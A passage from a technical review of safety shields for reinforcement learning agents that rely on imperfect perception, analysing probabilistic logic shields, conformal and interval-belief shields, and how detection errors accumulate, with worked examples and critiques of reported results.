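The same group had already tried the idea on the Atari game Road Runner. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) describes the system they used, FOSSIL, a forerunner of VSRL. The player is a bird that collects seed and must avoid a car and a coyote. FOSSIL finds the car and the coyote by template matching, sliding a stored picture of each across the frame to find the best fit. It does not look for the seed, which the agent learns about from the image.

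Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL offers no way to ensure that the template matching is robust. They also do not report how many collisions occurred in Road Runner, so the example shows how to set up the shield but not how well it protects the bird.

Learned detectors still have trouble with Atari. Delfosse and colleagues compared the positions they decoded from the console's memory with the output of SPACE and SPOC, two methods that learn to find objects without labels. Both scored below the 94% average for memory decoding, partly because many Atari objects are only a few pixels in size.

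*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) measured the errors of an improved version of SPACE, with an added classifier, on three games. The detector worked best in Boxing. In Pong it often failed to locate the ball. In Skiing it correctly detected only about four out of five objects, and it classified many trees as the player.

These errors would be serious for a monitor like VSRL's, which calculates the distance between the player and each hazard. If the detector mistakes a tree for the player, the tree is missing from the list of hazards and the monitor receives two player positions. Even if the detector never confused objects, a success rate of 80% per object would give a complete list of five objects in only 33% of frames, assuming independent errors.

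Newer detectors need little labelled data. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a person mark the objects in a few Atari frames, then extracts them from other frames with SAM2 or Cutie, general-purpose programs that outline objects in video. It also found that shrinking the frames to 64×64 pixels, as agents that learn a model of the game usually do, loses crucial details of the objects.

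*Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses detections from Seaquest frames that include each object's type, outline and estimated motion, which is close to what a shield would need. Its descriptions of the game also include the oxygen level and the number of divers on board, quantities that Goodall and Belardinelli use in their Seaquest safety formulas.

Both systems use the objects to help an agent play, not to block its actions. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 Seaquest shield relies on a learned model of the game instead of a detector. VSRL's combination of a trained detector and a proved monitor therefore remains untested on Atari.

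### Learning the symbols during play

VSRL needs a picture of every dangerous object before training starts. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026), the agent instead learns to read the image while it plays. In one task, Visual Sudoku, the agent sees a picture of the grid and fills in digits. The designer supplies the rules, such as that a cell can't hold two digits at once, and specifies when each action is allowed. The network is trained only on whether each move led to a violation, without labels for which digit is in which cell.

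The network's output feeds a logical circuit that gives zero probability to any grid description that breaks the rules. The method then takes the most likely description and blocks each action whose condition is not met in that description.

This guarantees that the description is consistent, but the description may still be wrong. A network that mistakes a 1 for a 7 can produce a legal grid and block the wrong moves. The agent also has to commit violations during training, because the network learns from them. Han and colleagues report far fewer violations than with other methods, but not zero. This is acceptable in Sudoku, where a violation does no harm. If a violation could destroy a robot, having to commit violations would defeat the purpose of shielding the agent during training.

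### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, needs no training on the particular objects. A designer can ask it in plain words whether a scene is dangerous. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested three such models on three robot tasks, varying the type of input and how many past images the models received. The models produced useful warnings before unsafe events, and the best set-up depended on the safety objective. All the tests used recorded data, so using the warnings to change a robot's actions remains future work.

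*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) uses a vision-language model to label statements about an image as true, false or unknown, and its planner treats "unknown" as false. A shield could use the same method, but the wording of the statement would matter whenever the label is "unknown". The shield would block the action if the statement is "the path is clear", but allow it if the statement is "there is an obstacle ahead".

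Other methods compute a safety score from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. The score is high if a frame matches captions of safe scenes better than captions of dangerous ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested what such a score responds to by applying it to recordings of a simulated racing car driven by policies that had never used the score.

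Over 180 episodes with 130 collisions, the score gave an apparent early warning, starting to fall about 20 steps before contact. However, it fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and by only 0.34 when the hazard was near, too little to distinguish from no change. Adding "not" to the safe captions barely changed the effect, whereas captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.

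Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how closely the frame resembles the scene in the captions, a racing car on a track. A car that is about to crash has often already turned away from the track. The fall in the score was clear from the driver's view but disappeared when the camera was above the car, although the car and the hazards were in the same places.

Better driving results don't prove that a score recognises hazards. In a second simulator, Tetteh and Fleming found no detectable difference in crash rates between agents trained with the score and agents trained with a constant in its place. A proved monitor couldn't use the score because the score provides neither object positions nor a bound on their error.

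*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model only during training. A smaller network learns to judge safety from the model's ratings, and the robot runs without the larger model. Errors in the ratings can carry over to the smaller network.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to VSRL's division of labour. Its system, CORE, uses a vision-language model to identify dangers in the camera image. For example, the model's output might be that the robot should avoid the area around a wet-floor sign. A second network finds the sign in the image, and a depth camera provides its position on the floor. A control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe area, then changes the robot's movement as little as possible.

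CORE can therefore react to hazards that nobody listed in advance. In tests, it prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that can't interpret the context, and it performed almost as well as a version that was given the correct rules.

CORE decides which parts of the floor are safe by counting how often the camera has classed each patch as safe or unsafe. If a patch has nine safe readings and one unsafe one, CORE puts the probability that it is safe at 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the robot may drive there. This filters out false alarms, but also a single correct detection of a hazard that the system missed nine times.

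The proof requires the system to recognise a danger before the robot enters it. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore model the probability of a failed detection explicitly, which VSRL doesn't do. They point out that a hazard that is hard to see in one frame will probably be hard to see in the next. If the system detects a hazard in 70% of frames and the errors are independent, the probability of missing it five times in a row is 0.2%. If the same cause affects all five frames, the probability can be as high as 30%.

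They deal with this by choosing a cautious detection probability and setting aside part of the permitted risk for situations where the model can't recognise the danger at all. The resulting guarantee is an average over many situations, so it doesn't protect a robot in a situation where the model can't recognise the danger. CORE also relies on the robot being able to stop at any time, whereas an Atari game continues while the player does nothing.

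## Passing detector probabilities into the shield's logic

VSRL's detector computes probabilities, but its monitor receives only a list of objects, so a hazard detected with a probability of 51% counts as much as one detected with 99%. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Wen-Chi Yang, Giuseppe Marra, Gavin Rens and Luc De Raedt feed the probabilities into the safety rules to calculate how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then makes risky actions less likely instead of blocking them.

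### A car at a red light

A neural network, which Yang and colleagues call a sensor, estimates the probabilities of a few safety-relevant facts from the image. The designer writes the safety rules in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. The rules cover only the next step or two, so the designer doesn't need a full model of the environment.

In AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), Yang works through an example. A car faces a red light, with another car to its right. The sensors put the probability of an obstacle at 80% in front, 20% on the left and 50% on the right. One rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle in front causes a crash 90% of the time:

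`0.9::crash :- obs_front, accelerate.`

Under two similar rules, the car crashes with probability 0.4 if it turns towards an obstacle on the left or right. Accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and is safe with probability 0.28.

The agent's policy $\pi$ gives each action $a$ a probability in state $s$. The shield multiplies it by the action's chance of being safe and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

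$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\mathit{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P_\pi(\mathit{safe} \mid s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\mathit{safe} \mid s) = \sum_{a} P(\mathit{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The denominator is the chance that an action drawn from the original policy is safe, which is 0.592 here.

| Action | Agent's probability | Chance of being safe | Probability after shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
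| do nothing | 10% | 100% | 16.9% |
| accelerate | 50% | 28% | 23.6% |
| brake | 10% | 100% | 16.9% |
| turn left | 10% | 92% | 15.5% |
| turn right | 20% | 80% | 27.0% |

The chance of a crash falls from 40.8% to 23.7%. The car still accelerates almost a quarter of the time, which accounts for most of the remaining risk. It also turns right more often than before, although one right turn in five ends in a crash. The shield raises the probability of any action that is safer than the policy's average, even if the action is dangerous.

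### What the guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues prove that shielding never makes a policy less safe in any state:

$$P_{\pi^+}(\mathit{safe} \mid s) \ge P_\pi(\mathit{safe} \mid s).$$

For an action drawn from the original policy, let $X$ be the probability that it is safe. The original policy's safety is the mean of $X$, and the shielded policy's safety is the mean of $X^2$ divided by the mean of $X$. The mean of $X^2$ is never smaller than the square of the mean of $X$, so the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original. The improvement equals the variance of $X$ divided by its mean.

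The shield therefore helps only if the agent spreads its choices over actions with different risks. If the agent always accelerates at the red light, the shield changes nothing. If it accelerates with probability 99% and otherwise brakes, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating only to 96.5%.

The shield removes an action only if its calculated probability of being safe is zero. When all these probabilities are either 0 or 1, the formula describes an ordinary blocking shield. If every action that the agent might choose has zero probability of being safe, the formula divides by zero and gives no policy.

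*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends the method to several agents and describes the same guarantee. The shield guarantees greater safety in expectation but not safety at each step, so unsafe actions can still occasionally occur.

The expectation also uses the logic program's probabilities. Suppose an agent turns left or right with equal probability, the only obstacle is on the right, and the sensors swap the two sides. The program calculates a 40% crash risk for turning left and none for turning right, when the reverse is true, so the shield lowers the probability of turning left to 37.5%. This reduces the crash risk calculated by the program from 20% to 15% but raises the true risk from 20% to 25%. The theorem still holds, but it does not limit true violations.

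The guarantee compares the two policies one step at a time. De Smet, Venturato and colleagues say this makes such shields less effective when safety requires reasoning over several steps. For example, a program that checks only the next square would react too late on the conveyor belt that ends in acid.

### What rounding loses, and what it doesn't

A blocking shield works with facts that are either true or false, so the sensors' probabilities have to be rounded first. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the sensors put the probability of fire at 60% above the agent, 40% to its right, and 10% each below it and to its left. After rounding, the shield treats the square above as on fire and the other three as clear. Moving right then looks as safe as staying put, although it has a 40% chance of taking the agent into fire.

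Rounding loses more information when a rule combines several uncertain facts. If a path crosses three squares and each has a 30% chance of containing fire, rounding each chance to zero marks the whole path as clear. ProbLog calculates a 66% chance of at least one fire, but it treats the three facts as independent, which they may not be. If the sensors detected a single fire and spread its probability over the three squares, the chance is 90%.

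Yet a shield that rounds can be safer than a probabilistic one, because it can block a risky action that the probabilistic shield only makes less likely. Suppose the agent in the fire example is equally likely to stay put or move in any of the four directions. Its risk is 24% without a shield, 17% with the probabilistic shield and 15% with rounding, which blocks the move with the 60% risk. A designer can also keep the probabilities and block every action whose risk exceeds a limit. With a limit of 20%, the agent could stay, move down or move left, and its risk would be under 7%.

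The action masking of Han and colleagues rounds in another way, by keeping only the most likely description of the image. If "no obstacle" has a probability of 40%, "obstacle nearby" 30% and "obstacle further away" 30%, this description contains no obstacle, although there is a 60% chance that one exists.

Even so, their method did much better than the probabilistic shield on Visual Sudoku. Depending on the size of the grid, 0.6% to 6.1% of episodes contained an illegal move with their method, compared with 16.1% to 53.7% with the probabilistic shield. Sudoku suits blocking because a move is either legal or not, and one illegal move counts against the whole episode. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because their method also uses the rules of Sudoku to exclude impossible readings of the grid.

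### Tests on grids and a race track

None of the three test environments runs on the Atari emulator, although AIhub's article describes them as Atari games. Two are 15×15 grids built with teaching software for Pac-Man, and the third is a simplified version of Car Racing from OpenAI Gym. In Stars, the agent collects stars and must avoid fires that don't move. In Pacman, ghosts replace the fires and chase the agent through the grid, and the shield has no information about how they move. In Car Racing, the car must stay off the grass. Each task has an easier and a harder setting.

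The agents see small greyscale images. The sensors are convolutional networks, a standard type of neural network for images. Yang and colleagues trained them beforehand on 2,000 to 3,000 randomly generated pictures and then left them unchanged. They report an accuracy above 99% on 100 further pictures, but even a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The formula also needs the sensors' probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that obstacles reported at 80% are really there 80% of the time, and high accuracy doesn't establish that.

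Yang and colleagues compared their agent with unshielded PPO and with a blocking shield that they call VSRL, which they adapted from the work of Hunt and colleagues. Their version uses the same sensors and rules as the probabilistic shield but rounds the sensor readings, and it omits Hunt and colleagues' object detector and proved braking formula. Yang and colleagues trained every agent for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

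The table, from an extended version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, gives the violations accumulated during training. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is 7,000 violations in Pacman with one ghost and 15,000 with two. "Perfect" means the shield receives the true facts, and "learned" means it receives the networks' output.

| Setting | PPO | Blocking, perfect | Probabilistic, perfect | Blocking, learned | Probabilistic, learned |
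|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, 10% slips | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

With learned sensors, Yang and colleagues report that their probabilistic shield led to 51.3% fewer violations than PPO and 24.5% fewer than the blocking shield. These percentages appear to be absolute differences on the 0-to-1 scale, not relative reductions. The reported violations average 0.78 for PPO, 0.55 for the blocking shield and 0.33 for the probabilistic one. These averages give differences of 46 and 23 percentage points, slightly less than reported, and relative reductions of 58% and 41%. The probabilistic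 agent also earned slightly more reward than either baseline.

Many violations remained. With two ghosts and learned sensors, 0.59 corresponds to about 8,900 captures during training, or one every 68 steps.

Yang and colleagues' results don't show that rounding the readings of sensors this accurate harms safety, although they conclude that it does. The blocking shield did about as well with rounded readings as with perfect ones, which need no rounding. The gap between it and the probabilistic shield was 24.5% with rounded readings and 25.7% with perfect ones, so removing the need to round didn't narrow it. Rounding introduces few errors when sensors are almost always right.

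With perfect sensors and the yes-or-no rules that Yang and colleagues use, both shields remove the same actions, so the difference must come from training. The probabilistic agent learns through its shield and receives a penalty, $-\alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\mathit{safe} \mid s)$, for policies that are unsafe according to the program. When Yang and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\alpha$ to zero, average violations with learned sensors rose from 0.33 to 0.49, close to the blocking shield's 0.55. They also chose the weight that gave the fewest violations in each setting, which favours their method a little because the blocking shield has no weight to adjust.

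### The car that keeps sliding

Most of the gap between the two shields comes from Car Racing, where the blocking shield was worse than no shield. Yang and colleagues report that it led to 18% more violations than unshielded PPO, even with perfect sensors. The 18% is again a difference on the 0-to-1 scale, between averages of 0.76 and 0.58.

They attribute the result to the car's inertia. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed or grip on the road. If there is grass on the left only, the rules forbid turning left and accelerating but allow doing nothing, which lets a car already sliding left end up on the grass. By the time a fast car's sensors detect the grass, it may be too late for any action to help.

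The rules have other gaps. No rule in the published program uses the sensor for grass in front of the car, and the program forbids nothing when there is grass on both sides.

Inertia explains why the shield fails to prevent violations, but not why it adds to them. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with insufficient sensors has to take slightly unsafe actions to learn, and that the blocking shield prevents this. With perfect sensors, however, their own shield also gives those actions a probability of zero and still does much better, so their argument can't explain the difference in that case. A more likely cause is how the agent learns behind the shield.

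We also can't conclude much about the original VSRL from this result, because Hunt and colleagues' braking formula accounts for the car's speed, which these rules don't.

### The price of looking further ahead

A designer can extend the rules to cover several steps. The shield then needs more sensors, because a ghost $H$ squares away can reach the agent within $H$ steps. In Pacman, the number of squares to watch grows from 4 for one step to 40 for four steps.

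The program also needs assumptions about how the agent and the ghosts move. With a horizon of two steps, Yang and colleagues assume that the agent stays put after its first move, and they treat a ghost as present in every square it could have reached. If a ghost is two squares above the agent and the agent doesn't move, the program calculates a 100% chance of collision. If the ghost chose at each step, with equal probability, to stay put or move in one of four directions, the chance would be 4%. The program's output therefore combines the sensors' uncertainty with a worst-case assumption about movement, so it isn't the true probability of a capture.

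Before training, ProbLog compiles the rules once into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that turns the sensors' probabilities into the safety of each action. The shield has to evaluate the circuit for every new image, and the circuit grows roughly exponentially with the horizon.

| Horizon | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation | Evaluation | Normalised violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
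| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | not reported |

If each decision takes one evaluation, the evaluations in a 600,000-step training run take less than two hours with a one-step shield, about four and a half days with a three-step shield and 190 days with a four-step shield. Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations and slightly raised reward. The two-step figures match those for one ghost with perfect sensors, so on that scale violations fell from about 5,700 with one step to 4,000 with three.

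### Learning the safety of a whole manoeuvre

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend the horizon without a larger logic program. Their agent chooses between options, which are ready-made sequences of actions such as driving to the next crossing on the left. The safety of an option $o$ is the chance that all of its steps are safe:

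$$P(\mathit{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\mathit{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the option takes. An option with five steps that are each 99% safe is therefore 95% safe.

Calculating this average directly would require a model of the environment, so Ascari and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to estimate it from experience. After each step, they move the critic's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. The shield then reweights the options with the formula that Yang and colleagues use for single actions.

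One test of the method used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. On one map, the agent repeats its previous action with a probability of 30%, much like sticky actions in Atari. The one-step logic program treats stopping as always safe, but an agent that chooses to stop right in front of a pedestrian may repeat its last move instead and hit them. A critic trained on actual outcomes can teach the agent to avoid the street where this happens.

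On this map, agents with the option shield had 98% fewer violations than agents with the one-step shield when Ascari and colleagues trained the critic beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic learned along with the agent. The options alone don't explain the improvement, because the shielded agents also had 79% to 99% fewer violations than agents that used the same options and learned from penalties for violations. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach its goal.

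The sensors in these tests are noise-free and the agent receives its coordinates instead of an image, so the results don't show how the method performs on pixel input. Ascari and colleagues prove that the exact calculation gives the right value for each option, but the trained critic only approximates that value. If the critic overrates a dangerous option, the shield will choose that option too often.

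In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025) apply probabilistic logic shields to MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games with lava and monsters. They, too, use perfect sensors, which read the game's symbols directly, but their worked example includes uncertainty. In it, an agent has a 70% chance of moving right, and the sensors give a 90% probability of lava there. The shield reduces the probability of that move to 19% and the overall risk of stepping into lava from 64% to 20%.

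To work with real images, Yang and colleagues needed sensors trained on pictures with known contents. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) reduces the need for such labels. The designer supplies the safety rules, and a network learns to recognise the facts in them from a robot's raw observations, even if the only labels are whether each rule was satisfied. These labels can leave the facts ambiguous. If a rule forbids a robot to move while a person is close and a blade is exposed, a network that swaps the two facts still predicts every label for that rule correctly. The error would show up only in another rule that uses one of the facts alone.

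None of these shields store information from earlier images, so they would also have trouble with the blinking ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. A program could instead keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible true state, and update it after every action and image. Yang and colleagues decided against this because the update requires a model of how the environment changes, and their method is meant to work without one.

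## How perception errors add up, and shields that bound them

A shield that gets its information from images has to interpret them correctly at every decision. Suppose a detector misses a hazard in 1% of decisions, and the misses are independent. The chance of no miss in $n$ decisions is $0.99^n$, which is about 37% for $n = 100$, so nearly two out of three runs of that length contain at least one miss. In a five-minute Atari game with 4,500 decisions, a miss is practically certain. For 99% of such games to have no misses, the detector could miss a hazard only about once in 450,000 decisions.

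A miss leads to a violation only if the agent also proposes a dangerous action at that moment. If the agent does so in one miss out of ten, the chance of getting through 100 decisions without a violation rises to about 90%.

### Why errors in successive frames are not independent

Ravichandran and colleagues noted that a hazard missed in one frame will probably be missed in the next. The share of runs with a miss can vary widely even when the average error rate is 1%. If the detector misses everything in one run out of 100 and nothing in the others, 99% of runs have no miss. If it fails exactly once in every run of 100 decisions, for example because an object blinks at a fixed rhythm, every run has a miss.

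Clustered errors affect fewer runs but do more harm in each, because the detector may miss the hazard in every frame where the shield could still have acted.

The error rate also depends on where the agent goes. Imagine a hazard that the agent can approach from 100 positions, and a detector that misses it from one of them. On test images from random positions, the error rate is 1%. The shield blocks the agent at the other 99 positions, so if crossing the hazard earns reward, training draws the agent to the one where it can cross. Once it spends 30% of its time there, the error rate is 30%, although the detector hasn't changed. This is an argument, not an experimental result. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) makes the underlying point that a new policy changes how often an agent visits each state, but not how likely the detector is to misread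 a given state.

### What zero violations in N trials show

If the true violation rate per trial is $p$, then $N$ independent trials all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 200 it could be as high as 1.5%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials.

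In a task called Refuel, Scarbro and Mangal recorded no failures in 200 runs with each of several shields, and they report a failure rate of 0% to 2%. The upper limit is 1.8% before rounding, slightly higher than the 1.5% a one-sided interval would give, because they use a two-sided interval. One of these shields reached a point in all 200 runs where it blocked every action, so a shield can avoid failures by stopping the task.

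The rule requires independent trials, and frames of the same game are not independent. If an agent plays 100 games of 1,000 decisions each without a violation, the defensible upper limit is 3% per game, not 0.003% per decision. The right unit also depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know how often training produces an unsafe agent, each training run is one trial, and five runs without an unsafe agent give an upper limit of 45%.

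The 3/N rule doesn't apply to Giacobbe and Kroening's audit, because its 30 starting states are not random trials.

### A set of readings instead of one

VSRL, the shield with an object detector, assumes a fixed error bound $\varepsilon$. A designer can instead estimate the errors from labelled images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which replaces a network's single answer with a set of answers.

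In the standard version, the designer runs the trained network on calibration images, which are labelled images it hasn't seen before, and records the probability it assigns to the true state in each. Suppose this probability is at least 8% for 95% of the images. The prediction set for a new image then contains every state to which the network assigns at least 8%. (The exact method makes a small correction for the number of calibration images.) The sets are larger when the network is less confident. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with at least 95% probability.

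The shield allows only the actions that are safe in every state of the prediction set $C$:

$$\mathrm{Allowed}(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \mathrm{Allowed}(s).$$

An aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway may go straight or right when it is left of the line, and straight or left when it is right of the line. If the prediction set contains both positions, only going straight is allowed. If the set contains both the far left, where the aircraft must turn right, and the far right, where it must turn left, no action is allowed. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck, and it ends the run in their tests. A real aircraft could stop, take another picture or alert a person.

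An action counts as safe in a single state if its risk over five steps, calculated much as in the Pac-Man shield, is at most $r$, which is set to 10%, 20% or 30%. The paper proves that an agent that always knows its true state and never gets stuck fails within $n$ steps with probability at most $1-(1-r)^n$. With $r = 10\%$ and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, so the guarantee is very weak even with perfect perception.

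Scarbro and colleagues describe their method as giving run-time safety guarantees under perception errors, but they leave the proof for misread images to future work. The proof is difficult because the calibration data come from an unshielded agent that acts at random. A shielded agent visits different states, where the network may be less accurate. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but they haven't tested whether this establishes the guarantee.

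For their case study, Scarbro and colleagues placed a wheeled robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway and took 5,500 camera images of 240×320 pixels. A network assigns each image to one of 15 states, which combine five distances from the centre line with three headings. About 825 images were used for calibration. The researchers counted how often each prediction set occurred for each true state, then used a model checker to calculate the outcomes from these counts rather than driving the robot through the simulator with the shield active.

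Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% made failures rarer and stuck runs more common. Scarbro and Mangal later tested the same shield in 200 runs of 20 steps. At 99.5%, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% reached the end. At 95%, none got stuck, but 75% failed. The accumulation of errors partly explains this. If each set has a 95% chance of containing the true state, and the sets are independent, all 20 contain it only 36% of the time.

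### Intervals for every misreading

The conformal shield treats each image independently, while Scarbro and Mangal's own shield keeps a belief state that it updates over time. They assume that the environment model used for these updates is exact, so only the perception is uncertain.

A table of probabilities $Z(o \mid s)$ describes the perception, where $s$ is the true state and $o$ is the network's reading. Each entry must be estimated from labelled data. If the data contain 200 images of a state and the network misreads six of them as the neighbouring state, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. If the network never makes this mistake in 200 images, the interval still extends to 1.8%.

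The guarantee depends on every interval containing its true value. With 16 states and 16 readings there are 256 intervals, and if each has a 5% chance of missing, some of them probably will. To limit the chance of any miss to 5%, the designer can divide the 5% among the 256 intervals, which makes them wider. For a mistake that never occurred in 200 images, the upper end of the interval rises from 1.8% to 4.5%.

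An ordinary belief update multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then rescales the results:

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s,a,s')\, b(s).$$

Since $Z$ is known only up to an interval, each update produces a set of beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states that don't change. The belief in state 1 is between 40% and 60%, and the network produces a reading that has a probability of 70% to 90% in state 1 and 20% to 40% in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 combines the least favourable values:

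$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 54\%.$$

The most favourable values give 87%. An action that is safe only in state 1 is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of only 54%, so the shield blocks it if the required level $\beta$ is 60%.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs has a shape whose number of corners can grow exponentially with time. The shield therefore stores only a lower and an upper limit for each state. These limits enclose every belief consistent with the readings, along with some that are not. The extra beliefs can make the shield block a safe action, but they can't make it allow an action that falls short of $\beta$.

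If the intervals contain the true probabilities, Scarbro and Mangal prove that

$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action allowed in the true state keeps the system in its safe region. The bound assumes that the run starts in that region and that the agent always has an allowed action. In all four case studies $\gamma$ is 1, so perception is the only source of risk in the bound. Even so, with $\beta = 95\%$ the bound falls to 36% for 20 steps and 28% for 25. To certify 99% over 20 steps, the shield would have to require 99.95% at each step.

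The model also assumes that each reading depends only on the current state, which fails when an error persists from frame to frame. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a hazard, and the network reports "clear" 3% of the time when the hazard is present and 97% of the time when it is absent. After one "clear", the probability of a hazard is 3%. After five, the calculated probability is about three in 100 million. But if glare that causes one wrong reading also causes the next four, the probability is still about 3%. Replacing the 3% error rate with an interval from 1% to 6% doesn't fix this, because after the first error the chance of another is close to 100%.

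### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four tasks:

- TaxiNet is the task of keeping an aircraft near the centre line, with 16 states and 16 possible readings. The misreading rates come from real data on a network that reads camera images.
- Obstacle is a gridworld with 50 states and only three readings.
- CartPole is the task of balancing a pole on a cart. It has 82 states and 82 readings, and Scarbro and Mangal trained the perception model themselves.
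- Refuel is a gridworld with 344 states and 29 readings, in which the agent must avoid obstacles and not run out of fuel.

Of the four tasks, only TaxiNet is tied to camera images. The misreading rates for Obstacle and Refuel are invented. In all four tasks, the test program draws readings from a table of probabilities, so no image passes through a network during a run.

The table compares the interval shield with three others. One uses only the latest reading, one keeps a single belief based on the estimated rates, and one, from a 2023 paper by Steven Carr and co-authors, tracks only which states are possible. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that failed, that got stuck and that reached the end. For shields with an adjustable $\beta$, the table gives results for the setting with the fewest failures.

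| Task | Latest reading | Single belief | Intervals | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | too slow | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| Refuel | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 | too slow | too large |

On TaxiNet, the interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield and completed slightly more runs. On Obstacle, it cut failures by two thirds but got stuck in four out of five runs. On CartPole, the choice of shield hardly mattered because the readings nearly identify the state.

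The results are consistent with the bound. At $\beta = 95\%$, 66% of TaxiNet runs had no failure, against a guaranteed 36%, and on Obstacle the figures were about 94% and 28%. Even a failure rate of 2% per step, as on TaxiNet, causes at least one failure in a third of 20-step runs.

The advantage of the intervals is less certain than it looks in the table. Scarbro and Mangal chose the best of nine settings using the same 200 runs that they report, which makes every adjustable shield look slightly better than it is. They also ran more TaxiNet tests, searching the intervals for misreading rates that cause many failures. At the best settings, the interval shield failed in 27% of these runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%.

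With the simulated camera images from the conformal study, the interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. It completed far more runs than the conformal shield at 99.5% confidence, but it also failed more often.

The interval shield is also slow. On TaxiNet, which has only 16 states, each decision takes 83 milliseconds, compared with about 0.01 milliseconds when tracking a single belief. An Atari game at normal speed needs a decision every 67 milliseconds and has far more states. A version that needs less computation tracks up to 500 sampled beliefs instead of enclosing all possible beliefs. It ran on all four tasks, but the proof doesn't apply to this version because it can miss the worst case.

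### Tracking only what is possible

The 2023 shield by Carr and co-authors needs no probabilities. The designer states which transitions can happen and which readings can occur in each state. The shield then keeps the set $B$ of all states that the agent could be in. After action $a$ and reading $z$, the new set contains every state that some state in $B$ can lead to and in which $z$ can occur:

$$B' = \{\, s' : \text{some } s \in B \text{ has } P(s,a,s') > 0, \text{ and } Z(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

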